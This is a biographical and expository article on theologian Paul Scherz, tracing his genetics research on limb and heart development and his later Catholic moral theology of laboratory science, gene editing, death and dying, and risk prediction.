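# Paul Scherz: from genetics research to the Catholic moral theology of technology

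## Genetics research, the move to theology and academic posts

Paul Scherz is a Catholic theologian who holds the Our Lady of Guadalupe chair of theology at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. He works in moral theology, the branch of theology that studies how people should act and what kind of people they should become, and writes mostly about science, medicine and technology. He started out as a biologist, taking a doctorate in genetics at Harvard and studying how embryos form limbs and hearts. He is an author of eleven research papers in that field. His books, which came later, deal with the character of scientists, the place of risk calculation in modern life, medicine that tries to predict disease, and artificial intelligence.

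The dates below come from Scherz's curriculum vitae of August 2024.

| Years | Institution | Degree or post | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | University of California, Berkeley | BA, molecular and cell biology | |
| 2001–2005 | Harvard University | PhD, genetics | Clifford Tabin |
| 2005–2007 | University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) | Postdoctoral fellow | Didier Stainier |
| 2008–2010 | University of Notre Dame | Master of Theological Studies (MTS), moral theology | |
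| 2010–2014 | University of Notre Dame | PhD, moral theology | Gerald McKenny |
| 2014–2018 | Catholic University of America | Assistant professor | |
| 2018–2023 | Catholic University of America | Associate professor | |
| 2023–2024 | University of Virginia | Associate professor | |
| 2024– | University of Notre Dame | Professor of theology | |

### Limbs: the Harvard papers

Scherz's first two papers appeared in 2001, the year he graduated from Berkeley. Both used gene trapping in mice, in which researchers insert DNA that interrupts a gene and shows where in the body that gene is active. He was sixth of eight authors on one, about the wiring of the brain, and sixth of sixteen on the other. He began his own line of research, on the limb bud, in Tabin's laboratory at Harvard.

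A limb bud is a small bulge on the side of an embryo that grows into an arm, leg or wing. Its cells start out much alike but form a thumb on one side and a little finger on the other. Much of this difference comes from a patch of tissue called the zone of polarizing activity, at the rear edge of the bud, where the little finger will form. The review *The role of timing in the development and evolution of the limb* recounts the classic experiment in which Saunders and colleagues grafted this patch onto the front edge of another bud, and the limb grew an extra set of digits in mirror image.

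The patch has this effect because its cells release a signalling protein called Sonic hedgehog (Shh). The protein passes to other cells, which respond by switching particular genes on or off. Cells that produce Shh have the same mirror-image effect as the patch when researchers move them to the front edge. Mice and chicks without working Shh in the limb bud grow a single misshapen digit.

The established explanation was that the concentration of Shh determines which digit a cell helps to build. Shh spreads from the rear, so nearby cells receive a lot of it and distant cells receive little. Biologists call a substance that works this way a morphogen. There is good evidence for such a gradient. Tickle and Towers (2017), in *Sonic Hedgehog Signaling in Limb Development*, cite measurements from the chick wing bud in which a slice from the rear had five to six times the Shh activity of a slice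 from the middle.

Harfe, Scherz and colleagues (2004) studied what becomes of the cells that make the Shh protein in *Evidence for an Expansion-Based Temporal Shh Gradient in Specifying Vertebrate Digit Identities*, published in *Cell*. Scherz is listed second of six authors and shared first authorship with Brian Harfe as an equal contributor. In mice, the team used a recombinase, an enzyme that rearranges DNA, to put a permanent genetic mark on cells that produced Shh. A marked cell passes the mark to all its descendants, including those that no longer make the protein, so the team could see which parts of the digits had come from the signalling zone.

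The descendants made up all of the two rearmost digits, which correspond to the ring and little fingers of a human hand, and part of the middle digit. Concentration alone does not easily explain this result. If both rear digits consist entirely of cells whose ancestors made Shh, then both began at the source, where the protein is most plentiful, and distance from the source cannot make them differ. The length of their exposure to Shh can still differ, because some cells leave the zone early as the bud expands and others stay. Harfe and colleagues proposed that concentration separates the front digits from one another, while the length of exposure separates the rearmost ones. Genetic experiments that restricted the limb cells' access to Shh gave results that fitted the model.

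The second paper of 2004 concerns how a limb stops growing. Scherz is the first of its four authors, which in biology usually means that he did most of the work. Limb outgrowth depends on a three-part loop. Shh from the rear of the bud causes neighbouring cells to make a second protein, Gremlin. Gremlin causes the tip of the bud to make a growth factor, Fgf, which drives outgrowth and maintains the production of Shh. Unless something interrupted it, this loop would keep reinforcing itself.

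*The Limb Bud Shh-Fgf Feedback Loop Is Terminated by Expansion* (Scherz, Harfe and colleagues, 2004) reports experiments on chick embryos that tested what breaks the loop. After the loop's genes had become less active, as they normally do, the researchers forced them back into high activity one at a time. Extra Shh no longer sustained Gremlin in the rear of the limb, so a lack of Shh alone could not explain why the loop had stopped. This was because cells that make Shh cannot make Gremlin, and neither can their descendants. As the descendants multiply, they form a widening barrier between the source of Shh and the cells that could still respond to it by making Gremlin. Eventually the signal no longer reaches those cells, Gremlin fades, and the loop breaks down.

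The limb bud's growth therefore produces what stops it. *Shh is out on a limb*, a Rockefeller University Press news item on the finding, described this process as a timing mechanism that limits the limb's size and number of digits. Scherz and his co-authors thought it could also explain the limb bud's regulative properties, meaning its ability to form a normal limb after a disturbance.

Two more papers from Tabin's laboratory came out in 2007, after Scherz had moved to California. In one, Scherz, McGlinn and Nissim, who were equal first authors, reported with Tabin that the rear digits of the vertebrate limb need extended exposure to Shh, as the 2004 model predicts. The other paper traced cell lineages through the chick limb bud, and Scherz was second of its four authors and again an equal contributor.

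The idea about exposure time has held up in part. *Inhibition of Shh signalling in the chick wing gives insights* describes a model in which Shh concentration specifies the three digits of the chick wing. The chick leg has an additional digit at the rear, formed from the signalling zone itself, which the model explains by the duration of Shh signalling. But *The role of timing in the development and evolution of the limb* describes the larger question as unresolved after more than 25 years of study, with evidence from chicks and mice partly in conflict.

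According to *Tbx2 Terminates Shh/Fgf Signaling in the Developing Mouse Limb Bud*, experiments in mice pointed to an alternative to the barrier model, a second loop in which Fgf begins to suppress Gremlin once there is enough Fgf. This explains how a limb limits its own size, but not why Gremlin is missing from the rear of the bud in particular. Scherz's barrier model does explain that, and it matches the order in which the signals fade in the chick, but nobody knew what prevented the descendants of Shh-producing cells from making Gremlin. The same paper offers a candidate in Tbx2, a protein that represses the Gremlin gene directly.

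### Hearts: the San Francisco papers

At UCSF, Scherz switched from studying limbs to studying the hearts of zebrafish, small fish with transparent embryos. A serious heart defect soon kills a mouse or chick embryo, but a zebrafish embryo can survive one for days because oxygen reaches its tissues by diffusion. This lets researchers watch a faulty heart at work.

The main result was a 2008 paper in the journal *Development*, with Scherz as first of four authors and Stainier as last. It studied the valve between the atrium and the ventricle, the heart's receiving and pumping chambers. Earlier studies had reported that this valve forms in fish much as it does in mice and chicks. In those animals, cells come loose from the lining of the heart, move into the jelly beneath it and build a soft cushion, which later becomes the valve's flaps, or leaflets. Scherz and his co-authors filmed living hearts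 at 70 to 160 frames a second, using a microscope that lights up one thin plane of tissue at a time. They found that the apparent cushion in preserved tissue was already a leaflet in the beating heart. Preservation makes the heart collapse, and a collapsed leaflet is easy to mistake for a cushion. The team found no loose cells at any stage they examined, and the lining folded inward as a continuous sheet.

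They then measured how well the valve worked by counting the blood cells that flowed backwards with each heartbeat. At 55 hours after fertilisation, before the folding began, there were about ten per beat. The average had fallen to 0.3 by 72 hours, and at 96 hours the team saw none in 113 heartbeats.

Drugs that block particular signals helped the team separate the parts of the mechanism. An inhibitor of the ErbB receptors made the valve roll in the wrong direction, and about 8.6 blood cells a beat leaked back at 72 hours. An inhibitor of the TGF-beta pathway kept the valve cells in a shape that could not compress and expand, and about 1.9 blood cells a beat leaked back. Blocking an enzyme called Cox2 gave the least expected result. The damage began outside the valve, in the muscle of the ventricle, whose cells became smaller and rounder. The muscle above the valve bent inward and carried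 the growing leaflet out of position, so the heart closed at a point where the lining was one cell thick, and about three blood cells a beat leaked back. The team restored the muscle cells to normal size, though not fully to their normal elongated shape, by adjusting either of two opposing signals that depend on Cox2.

Scherz and his co-authors suspected that folding arose in the zebrafish's own lineage, because sturgeon and dogfish, which belong to older lineages, do form cushions. They also warned against quick comparisons between species. A later study, *Cardiac forces regulate zebrafish heart valve delamination by modulating Nfat signaling*, compared beating hearts with stopped ones and also found the valve cells in an orderly arrangement. It describes the upper valve as forming by delamination, the separation of a sheet of tissue, whereas the 2008 paper described a fold.

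The second heart paper of 2008, again on zebrafish, concerned microRNA-138. A microRNA is a short strand of RNA that reduces the output of particular genes. Sarah Morton and Scherz were equal first authors among six. Different genes are active in different chambers of the heart, and without microRNA-138 the developing fish heart does not establish the right pattern for each chamber. *Genetic and Epigenetic Regulation of Cardiac Development*, a recent review, still lists this among the known roles of microRNAs in the heart.

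Scherz also had smaller roles in three studies of how cells respond to hedgehog signals. He was eighth of ten authors on a 2008 mouse paper, fourth of nine on a 2009 paper about the protein Smoothened, and third of five on a 2014 paper about the zebrafish gut. He also received his doctorate in theology in 2014.

### Leaving the laboratory

Scherz began the master's programme in theology at Notre Dame in 2008, the year both heart papers appeared. His scientific career was going well by outward measures. The Helen Hay Whitney Foundation, which funded his years at UCSF, accepts fewer than 5 per cent of applicants, according to Scherz. He had also turned down another national fellowship in 2004. He lectured on the zebrafish valve in Innsbruck as late as April 2008.

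No written source documents why Scherz left genetics. The staff profiles by the University of Notre Dame and the University of Virginia, both titled *Paul Scherz*, give the dates of the change but no motive. Scherz has discussed his reasons on the podcast of Collaborative Inquiries in Christian Theological Anthropology, a research programme that also funded his later work on risk. The episode's description on Audible, *Ep 5*, lists the reasons for the switch among the topics, along with trends in commercially driven science, but does not say what they were.

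*Science and Christian Ethics* (2019), Scherz's book on the moral formation of scientists, may not reflect his reasons for moving to theology in 2008, since it came out eleven years later. In a 2021 article for FOCUS, *How to Live Out the Christian Life in Scientific Research*, he still counted research, when things go well, "among the most fulfilling of careers".

### Training in moral theology

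Scherz wrote his doctorate under Gerald McKenny, a Christian ethicist whose subjects include biotechnology, and held a university fellowship from 2010 to 2014. He stayed close to scientists during these years, serving on a Notre Dame committee on ethics education in science and engineering and later on a working group on adult stem cells. Near the end of the doctorate, in October 2013, he spoke at Harvard Divinity School on "Science as a Christian Vocation". The lecture drew on Alasdair MacIntyre, a philosopher who helped to revive virtue ethics, and Michel Foucault, a French historian who studied how institutions shape the people inside them. Over the next five months he gave versions of it at Cambridge, Yale, Notre Dame and the Catholic University of America, which hired him in 2014.

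His later work draws repeatedly on three ideas. One is virtue ethics, which starts from character and good habits rather than from rules or outcomes alone. If a researcher hid an unwelcome result, a virtue ethicist would ask what habits the laboratory had taught, as well as which rule the researcher broke. Scherz is particularly interested in the version that the Stoics developed in ancient Greece and Rome, according to his department profile at the University of Notre Dame.

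In the tradition of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, prudence is the virtue of judging well what to do in a particular situation. A prudent person in this sense may decide that a danger is worth facing, although in everyday English the word suggests caution.

The technocratic paradigm is Pope Francis's name for a habit of seeing people and nature mainly as things to control and make efficient. Francis set out the idea in *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 letter on the environment. Scherz was lecturing on the letter's treatment of science and technology by October of that year.

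### Academic posts

Scherz first taught in his new field in 2009, when he was still a master's student, with a course on the philosophy of biomedical ethics at Indiana University South Bend. He later spent nine years at the Catholic University of America in Washington, where his courses ranged from health care ethics for nursing students to a class on technology and theology. From 2017 he co-chaired the university's programme in Catholic clinical bioethics and held an adjunct post in Georgetown University's department of medicine.

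Scherz spent the 2023–2024 academic year at Virginia, where he taught religion and health care ethics in the department of religious studies and sat on the advisory board for the human biology degree. He returned to Notre Dame in 2024 as a full professor and is also a programme chair of the Notre Dame–IBM Tech Ethics Lab.

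## Ethics of laboratory science and bioethics

In his first book, *Science and Christian Ethics* (2019), Scherz asks how working in a modern laboratory affects a scientist's character. He argues that research now trains people to compete and sell, and that this training lies behind much of what has gone wrong in science: fraud, burnout, a shortage of real innovation, and results that other laboratories cannot reproduce. As a remedy, he thinks scientists need spiritual exercises, an unusual proposal in research ethics.

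The book grew out of lectures Scherz gave in 2013 and 2014 on science as a Christian vocation. By January 2014, when he gave the lecture at Yale, its title included the phrase "an Entrepreneurial Age", according to his curriculum vitae. A grant of $38,060 helped him complete the manuscript, then called "Science as a Christian Practice", in 2015–2016. Meanwhile, he published parts of the project as articles. "Knowledge and the Scientist-Entrepreneur" (2015) appeared in a theological journal, and "Trivial Pursuits: The Decline of Scientific Research" (2016) appeared in *The Hedgehog Review*, which has a general readership.

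### The scientist as entrepreneur

Scherz's argument starts with entrepreneurial science, which is research organised around competition for grants, patents and commercial products. He traces it to governments and businesses that wanted research to stimulate economic growth. In his 2021 FOCUS essay for Christian researchers, he describes its effects over forty years: faculty research posts became scarcer, funders approved a smaller share of grant applications, and more employers judged scientists by counting their papers, grants and patents.

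These pressures change how scientists do research. Scherz gives the example of a researcher who spends two years on a study that disproves her theory. She has learned something, but journals rarely want negative results, and the failure may leave her without a job. Some scientists in her position invent data, but Scherz is more worried about those who drop a few awkward data points, search the data until they find some correlation, or rush an experiment to meet a grant deadline. According to Tim Grennan, a professor of internal medicine who reviewed the book, Scherz also points to drug company sponsors that insist on approving research before publication and are unwilling to publish unfavourable findings.

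Scherz then turns from scientists' conduct to their character. Laboratory work already encourages what he calls an instrumentalist stance, a habit of seeing things as material to manipulate. Some of this is unavoidable, since geneticists often have to break a gene to learn what it does. The entrepreneurial ideal directs this habit towards profit, so that scientists come to see the world as what Scherz calls "material for use or sale". He blames this ideal more than the institutions built around it.

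This is how he explains the replication crisis, the discovery that many published results do not hold up when other scientists repeat the experiment. Scherz reports that systematic replication attempts in psychology and biomedicine have frequently reproduced fewer than half of the results tested.

He also blames the entrepreneurial ideal for a series of fads. Gene therapy, genomics and regenerative medicine each attracted money and press coverage as a coming revolution, and in his view mostly failed to improve health care. This part of his argument has held up less well, since a technology that develops slowly can look oversold for a decade or two. American regulators approved a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness in late 2017, and by 2022 Scherz was welcoming early results from gene editing in sickle-cell disease.

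### Practices, exercises and frank speech

Scherz takes his two models of moral reform from Alasdair MacIntyre and Michel Foucault. MacIntyre defines a practice as a shared activity, such as chess or physics, that has its own standards of excellence and offers rewards people can get only by doing it well. A physicist can win money or fame in other ways, but can get the satisfaction of solving a physics problem only by doing physics. On this view, which goes back to Aristotle, people become virtuous through habit and in good company, much as apprentices learn a craft.

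Apprenticeship works badly if the community is bad. An apprentice in a laboratory that rewards haste will learn haste, and learn it better the longer he stays. MacIntyre's solution is to form small communities devoted to better practices, which means social change has to come before personal change.

Foucault found a different solution in the Stoics. He studied what he called practices of the self, exercises in meditation and self-denial through which people gradually change how they see the world. A person inside a corrupt institution can do these exercises without waiting for it to improve. Foucault also thought such personal change was a necessary part of political change. Scherz sides with him against many prominent virtue ethicists, but prefers the version of the exercises that early Christians adapted from the Stoics.

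In the 2021 essay, Scherz gives the example of Catholics who pray the Sorrowful Mysteries of the rosary, a set of meditations on the suffering and death of Christ, and so learn to expect hardship and meet it with trust in God. Reading Scripture and fasting in Lent serve the same purpose. He argues that a failed experiment looks different to someone who does not regard a research career as the final end of life. He also recommends friendships outside the laboratory, for instance through the Society of Catholic Scientists, because people come to resemble those they admire.

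The virtue Scherz develops most fully is parrhesia, Greek for frank speech. *The Legal Suppression of Scientific Data and the Christian Virtue of Parrhesia* (2015) examines the situation of scientists who find evidence of a danger to health or the environment. Powerful interest groups respond by manufacturing doubt, partly by attacking the scientists, and Scherz argues that the legal standard for admitting scientific evidence in court helps them. Researchers in this position need the courage to tell the truth at some risk to their careers. Foucault described that courage as parrhesia, and Scherz adds that Christians can also draw it from their confidence in God. He later devoted a chapter of the book to "truth-speaking."

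Scherz added prudence to the discussion in "Risk, Prudence, and Moral Formation in the Laboratory" (*Journal of Moral Education*, 2018). He had first presented the paper at a 2016 Notre Dame symposium on virtue in science.

### Could better character end the replication crisis?

In a short statement of the project for the Institute for Human Ecology at the Catholic University of America, Scherz attributes the crisis to widespread carelessness in experimental design, testing and statistical analysis. He accepts that a few dishonest people did not cause it. Carelessness is at least partly a fault of character, but some of the statistical problems would remain even if every scientist were honest and careful by the standards of the field.

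If journals print only positive results, the scientific literature can fill with errors even if nobody cheats. For example, when laboratories test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, the usual statistical threshold lets through 5 per cent of the 900 false ones by chance, or 45 false positives. Small experiments that detect only 20 per cent of the real effects yield 20 true positives, so 45 of the 65 positive results, or 69 per cent, are wrong. Larger experiments that detect 80 per cent of the real effects would reduce the proportion to 45 in 125, or 36 per cent.

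Scherz could reply that people who cared more about truth would run larger experiments and learn better statistics. Some would, and *Docility is not Passiveness*, a laboratory study by Beeler and Bezuidenhout (2018), gives this reply some support. They use "docility" in an old sense, meaning a readiness to learn while staying critical of what one is taught, and their case studies link it to the everyday work of making results reproducible. But a virtuous scientist with a small budget still runs small experiments. Her scruples may also mean that the job goes to a rival with more papers, who then trains the next group of students.

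The standard remedies Scherz has in mind are more of the research-ethics training that scientists have received since the 1980s and more intensive evaluation. He objects that they lack an adequate account of how people form good dispositions. This is a fair objection to a compulsory ethics course. It has less force against reforms such as larger samples, analysis plans registered in advance, and journals that accept negative results, because these can improve the literature even if scientists' characters stay the same. Scherz's account is more persuasive about the temptation to massage data and about why honest people burn out and leave.

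Reviewers have mostly praised the book. Grennan raises no objection, but he observes that Scherz concentrates on changing the individual rather than the scientific enterprise. In the final chapter, Scherz describes changing the system of practice as the book's central aim. His focus on the individual serves that aim only if Foucault was right that personal change helps bring about political change, and a few praying scientists would probably struggle to change a large laboratory.

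The review extracts selected by the book's publisher, Cambridge University Press, are also favourable, and one is by Gerald McKenny, who supervised Scherz's doctorate in theology. The theologian Neil Messer called the book "troubling and challenging, but essential, reading" for anyone worried about the state of science. A reviewer in *The Heythrop Journal* thought that readers of any religion or none could appreciate its advice on changing scientific culture. That claim is more plausible for the book's diagnosis than for its exercises, several of which presuppose belief in God.

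### Gene editing

In his bioethics work from the same years, Scherz similarly studies how the daily use of biomedical technology shapes the way researchers, doctors and patients see the body.

Gene editing was an obvious subject for a former geneticist. In CRISPR, the leading method, a short guide RNA finds a matching stretch of DNA, and a protein, usually Cas9, cuts the DNA there. The cell then repairs the cut, usually with small mistakes that disable the gene. Researchers can also supply a new piece of DNA for the cell to insert, but this succeeds much less often.

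In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of babies from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had disabled a gene called CCR5, which he hoped would protect the children against HIV. In *The Rapidly Evolving Debate Over CRISPR*, written in response, Scherz (2019) welcomed the use of CRISPR in research and in somatic therapy, which treats cells that a patient does not pass on to children. Scherz rejected germline editing, at least in its current forms, which alters embryos, eggs or sperm and so affects later generations.

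Some of Scherz's objections to editing human embryos were technical. Editing may reach only some of an embryo's cells, Cas9 may cut in the wrong place, and the repair may produce an unplanned mutation. Even a perfect edit can do harm, because most genes have more than one function. For example, people who naturally lack a working CCR5 gene resist HIV but may be more vulnerable to West Nile virus. Unlike a sick adult, an embryo cannot consent to such risks.

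Scherz's other concern was power over the next generation. Germline editing currently relies on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which the Catholic Church opposes because it separates procreation from sex and because clinics discard embryos. Scherz also feared that editing might lead to practices like the one proposed by the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who has argued for producing many embryos so that parents can select the one with the best traits. Scherz saw a eugenic mentality in this. He Jiankui's experiment, Scherz noted, was already an enhancement, since the embryos had no genetic disease to cure.

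Michael Redinger and Jacob Poliskey, of Western Michigan University's medical school, answered him in the same journal with *Will CRISPR Ever Get Around IVF* (2021). They expected scientists to solve the technical problems, which would then no longer be an ethical barrier. They also described a method called GONAD that avoids IVF. Researchers inject the editing agent into a pregnant mouse's fallopian tube and apply an electric pulse, so the embryo never leaves the mother. By 2018 the method introduced small insertions or deletions in 97 per cent of the offspring. Redinger and Poliskey thought a future version might be morally acceptable to Catholics as a treatment for disease.

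The letter shows how much of Scherz's case rested on the state of the technology in 2019. But the 97 per cent figure measures how often the method disrupts a gene, and Scherz had pointed out that most genetic therapies would need to repair one. Redinger and Poliskey also conceded that GONAD does nothing to separate treatment from enhancement or to protect future generations.

Scherz returned to the subject in *Editing the Body* (2022) without mentioning their letter. He now granted that researchers would solve many of the technical problems, and had already solved some in particular cases, but he still treated IVF as necessary for current methods. He mainly criticized the word "editing", which reminded him of an early mentor in genetics who edited drafts with scissors and paste and left him a sheaf of mismatched paper to sort out, whereas CRISPR enthusiasts have word processing in mind.

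Scherz argues that comparing a genome to software is misleading, because hundreds of genes may each slightly alter the chance of heart disease, and upbringing and nutrition also affect how traits develop. If people do think of the body as a text, he would rather they treat it as a classic and correct it only occasionally and with care.

### Brain death, cell lines and dying

Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, strongly influenced the image of the body as a program. In the 2022 article "How the Body Became Integrated", Scherz argues that it also shaped the definition of death. Doctors have used a brain-based criterion for death since 1968. *Brain death debates* recounts how Bernat, Culver and Gert justified this criterion in 1981, arguing that life requires the integration of the organism and that the brain is responsible for that integration.

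Scherz finds two meanings in the word "integration". One, from neuroscience, concerns how an organism responds to its surroundings. The other, from cybernetics, concerns homeostasis, the maintenance of stable conditions inside the body. Recent disputes have mostly been about homeostasis, which makes the brain criterion for death awkward to defend, since a brain-dead patient on a ventilator is still warm and has a beating heart. Scherz would discard the cybernetic meaning. He thinks an account of life based on the organism's response to its surroundings gives both sides a better basis for argument.

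Catholics disagreed about whether accepting the COVID-19 vaccines meant complicity in abortion, because some cell lines used in vaccine work descend from fetal tissue. A cell line is a culture of cells that laboratories can keep growing for long periods, as Science News' *How making a COVID-19 vaccine confronts thorny ethical issues* explains. In March 2021 a group of Catholic scholars who oppose abortion declared that accepting the vaccines neither meant complicity in abortion nor showed disrespect for the remains of the unborn. Some other opponents of abortion criticised the scholars, and *Cell Lines of Illicit Origins and Vaccines* (2023) defends the statement's main claims.

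In the title of his contribution, also from 2021, Scherz asks whether immortalized cell lines are artifacts, and he connects the question to the treatment of human tissue as a commodity. The answer matters to the dispute because people do not normally owe a manufactured object the respect they owe human remains.

Scherz's work on dying draws on the Stoics, whom many ethicists consider inhuman for rejecting grief. In *Grief, Death, and Longing in Stoic and Christian Ethics* (2017), he defends them by arguing that grief and the fear of death distract people from the present, where they have others to care for and loved ones to be grateful for. Early Christian writers such as Ambrose, a fourth-century bishop of Milan, kept much of this teaching, including the rejection of grief. But because they believed in the resurrection and hoped to see the dead again, they approved of longing for them.

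This interest led to *The Evening of Life* (2020), a collection on ageing and dying well that Scherz edited with Joseph E. Davis after a 2018 symposium at the University of Virginia. Scherz wrote the conclusion and the chapter "Beyond Autonomy and Avoidance".

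## From genetic risk to algorithmic prediction

When Scherz entered genetics in the 1990s, researchers aimed to find the genes behind diseases and then cure the diseases with drugs or gene editing. But most diseases did not match up with single genes, and simple cures were out of reach. In his account, researchers had large amounts of data and expensive sequencing machines to put to use, so they turned to predicting who might fall ill. Catholic Health World's *What are the risks of knowing more about risk?* (2025) reports that Scherz told this history in a webinar for the Catholic Health Association.

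In an interview with Charles Camosy, *‘Predictions of future danger’*, Scherz traces his interest in risk to this change. A risk here is a possible future harm expressed as a probability, usually calculated from population data. Companies such as 23andMe sell customers lists of such risks, for example a slightly higher risk of colon cancer and a slightly lower risk of diabetes. Some people respond drastically, like the women with a genetic risk of breast cancer who have both breasts removed as a precaution. Others learn of a danger they can do nothing about, such as Alzheimer's disease, and can only worry. Scherz then noticed that ordinary medicine also treats risk factors that are not diseases, like high cholesterol, and that insurance, finance, public policy and social media depend on similar predictions. His project on genetic risk grew into a book about risk in general.

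### Gene drives and the parts of prudence

An early step was *Prudence, Precaution, and Uncertainty* (2017), an article in *The Thomist* on gene drives. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive is an engineered gene that copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. It can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use gene drives against mosquitoes that transmit disease and to protect endangered species, but a drive might also damage a whole ecosystem.

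As of 2017, nobody had released a gene drive into the wild, so there were no past releases from which to calculate the odds of disaster. One response is precaution, which means restraining a technology when its possible harms are highly uncertain. Critics dismiss this as panic. The Hastings Center's *Off Ramps Rather than Barricades in Governance of Emerging Technologies* describes an article that defends precaution as compatible with support for science. It also notes that a committee of the US National Academies had recommended a precautionary approach to gene drives.

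Scherz assessed the technology using what Aquinas called the quasi-integral parts of prudence, eight abilities that a good decision needs: memory, understanding, docility, shrewdness, reasoning, foresight, circumspection and caution. For a gene drive, memory would include earlier attempts at pest control that went wrong, such as the release of cane toads in Australia. Docility would mean listening to ecologists and to people who live with malaria. Caution is only one of the eight, so prudence cannot mean refusing every technology whose effects are uncertain. A probability cannot settle the decision either, because it bears mainly on foresight.

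### From selection to surveillance

At a bioethics conference in June 2018, Scherz described two ways of understanding genetics. According to the abstract of his talk, *From Selection to Surveillance* (Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity, 2018), people believed for much of the twentieth century that particular gene variants invariably led to particular traits. Some scholars compared the genome to Aristotle's idea of the soul. This determinism encouraged programmes of selection, in which Scherz includes state eugenics and prenatal genetic screening.

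The Human Genome Project helped show that the picture was too simple, and that many variants only raise or lower a risk. Scherz called the newer view the surveillance paradigm. In this view, nobody is simply healthy, because everyone is at risk of something and has a duty to keep watch and intervene. Bryan Just's *A Recap of the Center’s 25th Annual Summer Conference* (2018) lists the dangers Scherz saw in it. People come to think of living "at risk" as normal, grasp for control where they might have trusted God, and regard their own bodies as a source of threats. Scherz developed the contrast in two talks in 2019, one on consumer genetic tests and one called "Being Human as Being at Risk", at the Lumen Christi Institute's *The Human Person in an Age of Biotechnology* symposium.

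The same year, he turned from patients to researchers in "The Displacement of Human Judgment in Science", an article on biomedical research in the age of big data. A modern genetic study may compare millions of variants in hundreds of thousands of people and list those that are more common among the sick. Such a list can help predict a disease without explaining how it arises, the kind of question Scherz had asked about limbs and hearts. The article appeared in an issue of *Social Research* he edited with Joseph E. Davis. Davis and Scherz (2019), in *Persons Without Qualities*, argue that the enthusiasm for algorithms reflects an old desire for certainty and "objective" knowledge as well as their usefulness. That desire is partly justified, because fixed statistical procedures limit researchers' freedom to find what they hoped to find, a failing Scherz had criticised in *Science and Christian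 Ethics*.

Two articles in *Christian Bioethics* applied the argument to medicine as a whole. The first, from 2020, warns of "the dangers of health care as risk reduction" and connects it with physical enhancement. Lowering a healthy person's risk cures nothing, and a lower risk would always be better, so it is hard to say where treatment ends and enhancement begins. "No Acceptable Losses: Risk, Prevention, and Justice" appeared in a 2023 issue on medicine and risk that Scherz edited with Farr Curlin, a physician. Prevention raises a problem of justice because the people harmed by a drug's side effects are often not the people it saves.

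### How probability came to govern decisions

Scherz set out the general argument in *Tomorrow's Troubles* (2022). The title comes from the Sermon on the Mount, where Jesus tells his listeners not to worry about tomorrow. A grant of $137,130 from the John Templeton Foundation supported the project.

The book opens with a history of ideas about chance. Some ancient philosophers attributed chance events to atoms that swerved at random. Aristotle thought such events had causes but had no way to estimate how likely they were, and early Christian writers treated chance as part of God's providence. Law & Liberty's *Analyzing Anxiety*, a review of the book, follows Scherz's history to the seventeenth century, when Blaise Pascal worked out how gamblers should divide the pot if they have to stop a game early. Suppose two players have staked equal sums on who will be first to win three rounds, and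 one leads by two rounds to one. The leader has a one-in-two chance of winning the next round and, if that round is lost, a one-in-two chance of winning the last. The leader's overall chance of winning is therefore three in four, so the leader should take three quarters of the pot.

Pascal applied similar reasoning to belief in God, and later theorists extended it to decisions of every kind. In the standard version, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Scherz objects that people are now expected to use what began as a tool. He writes that "to be rational now means to gamble", so someone who does not weigh the risks of a fatty meal seems irresponsible as well as unwise.

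Part I explains why he thinks this breeds anxiety. One reason is its picture of time. A decision tree shows the future as branches, all visible at once, and the person choosing has to compare them. Afterwards, the person still imagines the rejected branches as lives that might have been better. "A Time of Regret" (2023), a short essay Scherz wrote for *The Hedgehog Review*, discusses this new experience of time. He contrasts it with the view of the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who held that people live through time as a continuous flow in which memories and feelings shape what comes next, with no isolated moment when the future splits into branches.

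Another reason is that the calculation can rank outcomes but cannot establish what is worth wanting, and in practice people tend to make security their goal. Nobody can achieve complete security, yet anyone who could have foreseen a harm now seems responsible for it. In a 2023 review of *Tomorrow's Troubles* for Reading Religion, the Anglican priest Mark Brians says people end up acting like little gods, charged with foreseeing everything.

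Decision theory offers some protection against this. It separates the quality of a decision from its outcome, so a bet can lose and still have been sensible, and it gives people a reason to ignore very small dangers. A person who understood it well might regret less. Scherz's argument is stronger against the habit of trying to optimise every choice, which many people have acquired without learning the mathematics.

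### Prediction and control

Part II moves from people who calculate their own risks to institutions that calculate the risks other people pose. Predictions of this kind rely on past data and on regular behaviour. If people behave unpredictably, an institution can improve its forecasts by making them more predictable, and Scherz thinks that many now do. He describes four methods:

- Nudging: an official or employer arranges a choice so that most people drift towards the preferred option, for example by enrolling staff in a pension unless they object.
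- "Depositing the will in the environment": designers build a rule into the surroundings. A speed bump slows drivers whether or not they agree with the limit.
- Social physics: analysts model the movements and contacts of crowds much as physicists model particles.
- Surveillance capitalism: companies collect data on what people do in order to predict and influence what they will do next. YouTube and TikTok, in Scherz's example, use a person's viewing history to arrange videos so that the person stays longer.

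Scherz thinks that two rival political philosophies, managerial government and neoliberalism, both treat people as members of a predictable population. Managerial government relies on experts to protect the public from danger, which limits freedom somewhat. Neoliberalism leaves individuals to take risks in the market and bear the losses, although they start from very unequal positions.

The part ends with a chapter on algorithms and the demonic. Scherz takes the idea of the demonic from Romano Guardini, a twentieth-century Catholic theologian. Here it describes people who find responsibility for every possible future too heavy and so give up their freedom, until automatic responses take over much of their conduct.

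One objection to this part of the argument is that predictions often inform people without controlling them. People who hear a weather forecast can still choose to go out in the rain, and a patient who learns of a high risk of stroke has more options than before. Predicting behaviour is also easier than changing it. Scherz accepts that some uses are harmless, such as encouraging people to eat vegetables or save for retirement. His case is strongest when people cannot see the predictions made about them, or when someone with power over them acts on those predictions. A score that informs a patient in a doctor's office may constrain that patient if an insurer uses it to set a price. Scherz returned to algorithmic governance in a chapter of *Reclaiming Human Agency*.

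### Prudence and providence

The alternative in Part III still uses probabilities. Scherz told Camosy that risk analysis has done "tremendous good", especially when governments assess new medicines, technologies or large projects. He objects to overconfidence, which he thinks contributed to the financial crisis of 2008, and to the use of managerial tools in private life. In the book he calls risk assessment "an aid to deliberation". A prudent person starts by asking what a decision is for, and considers other people's advice and the probabilities along the way.

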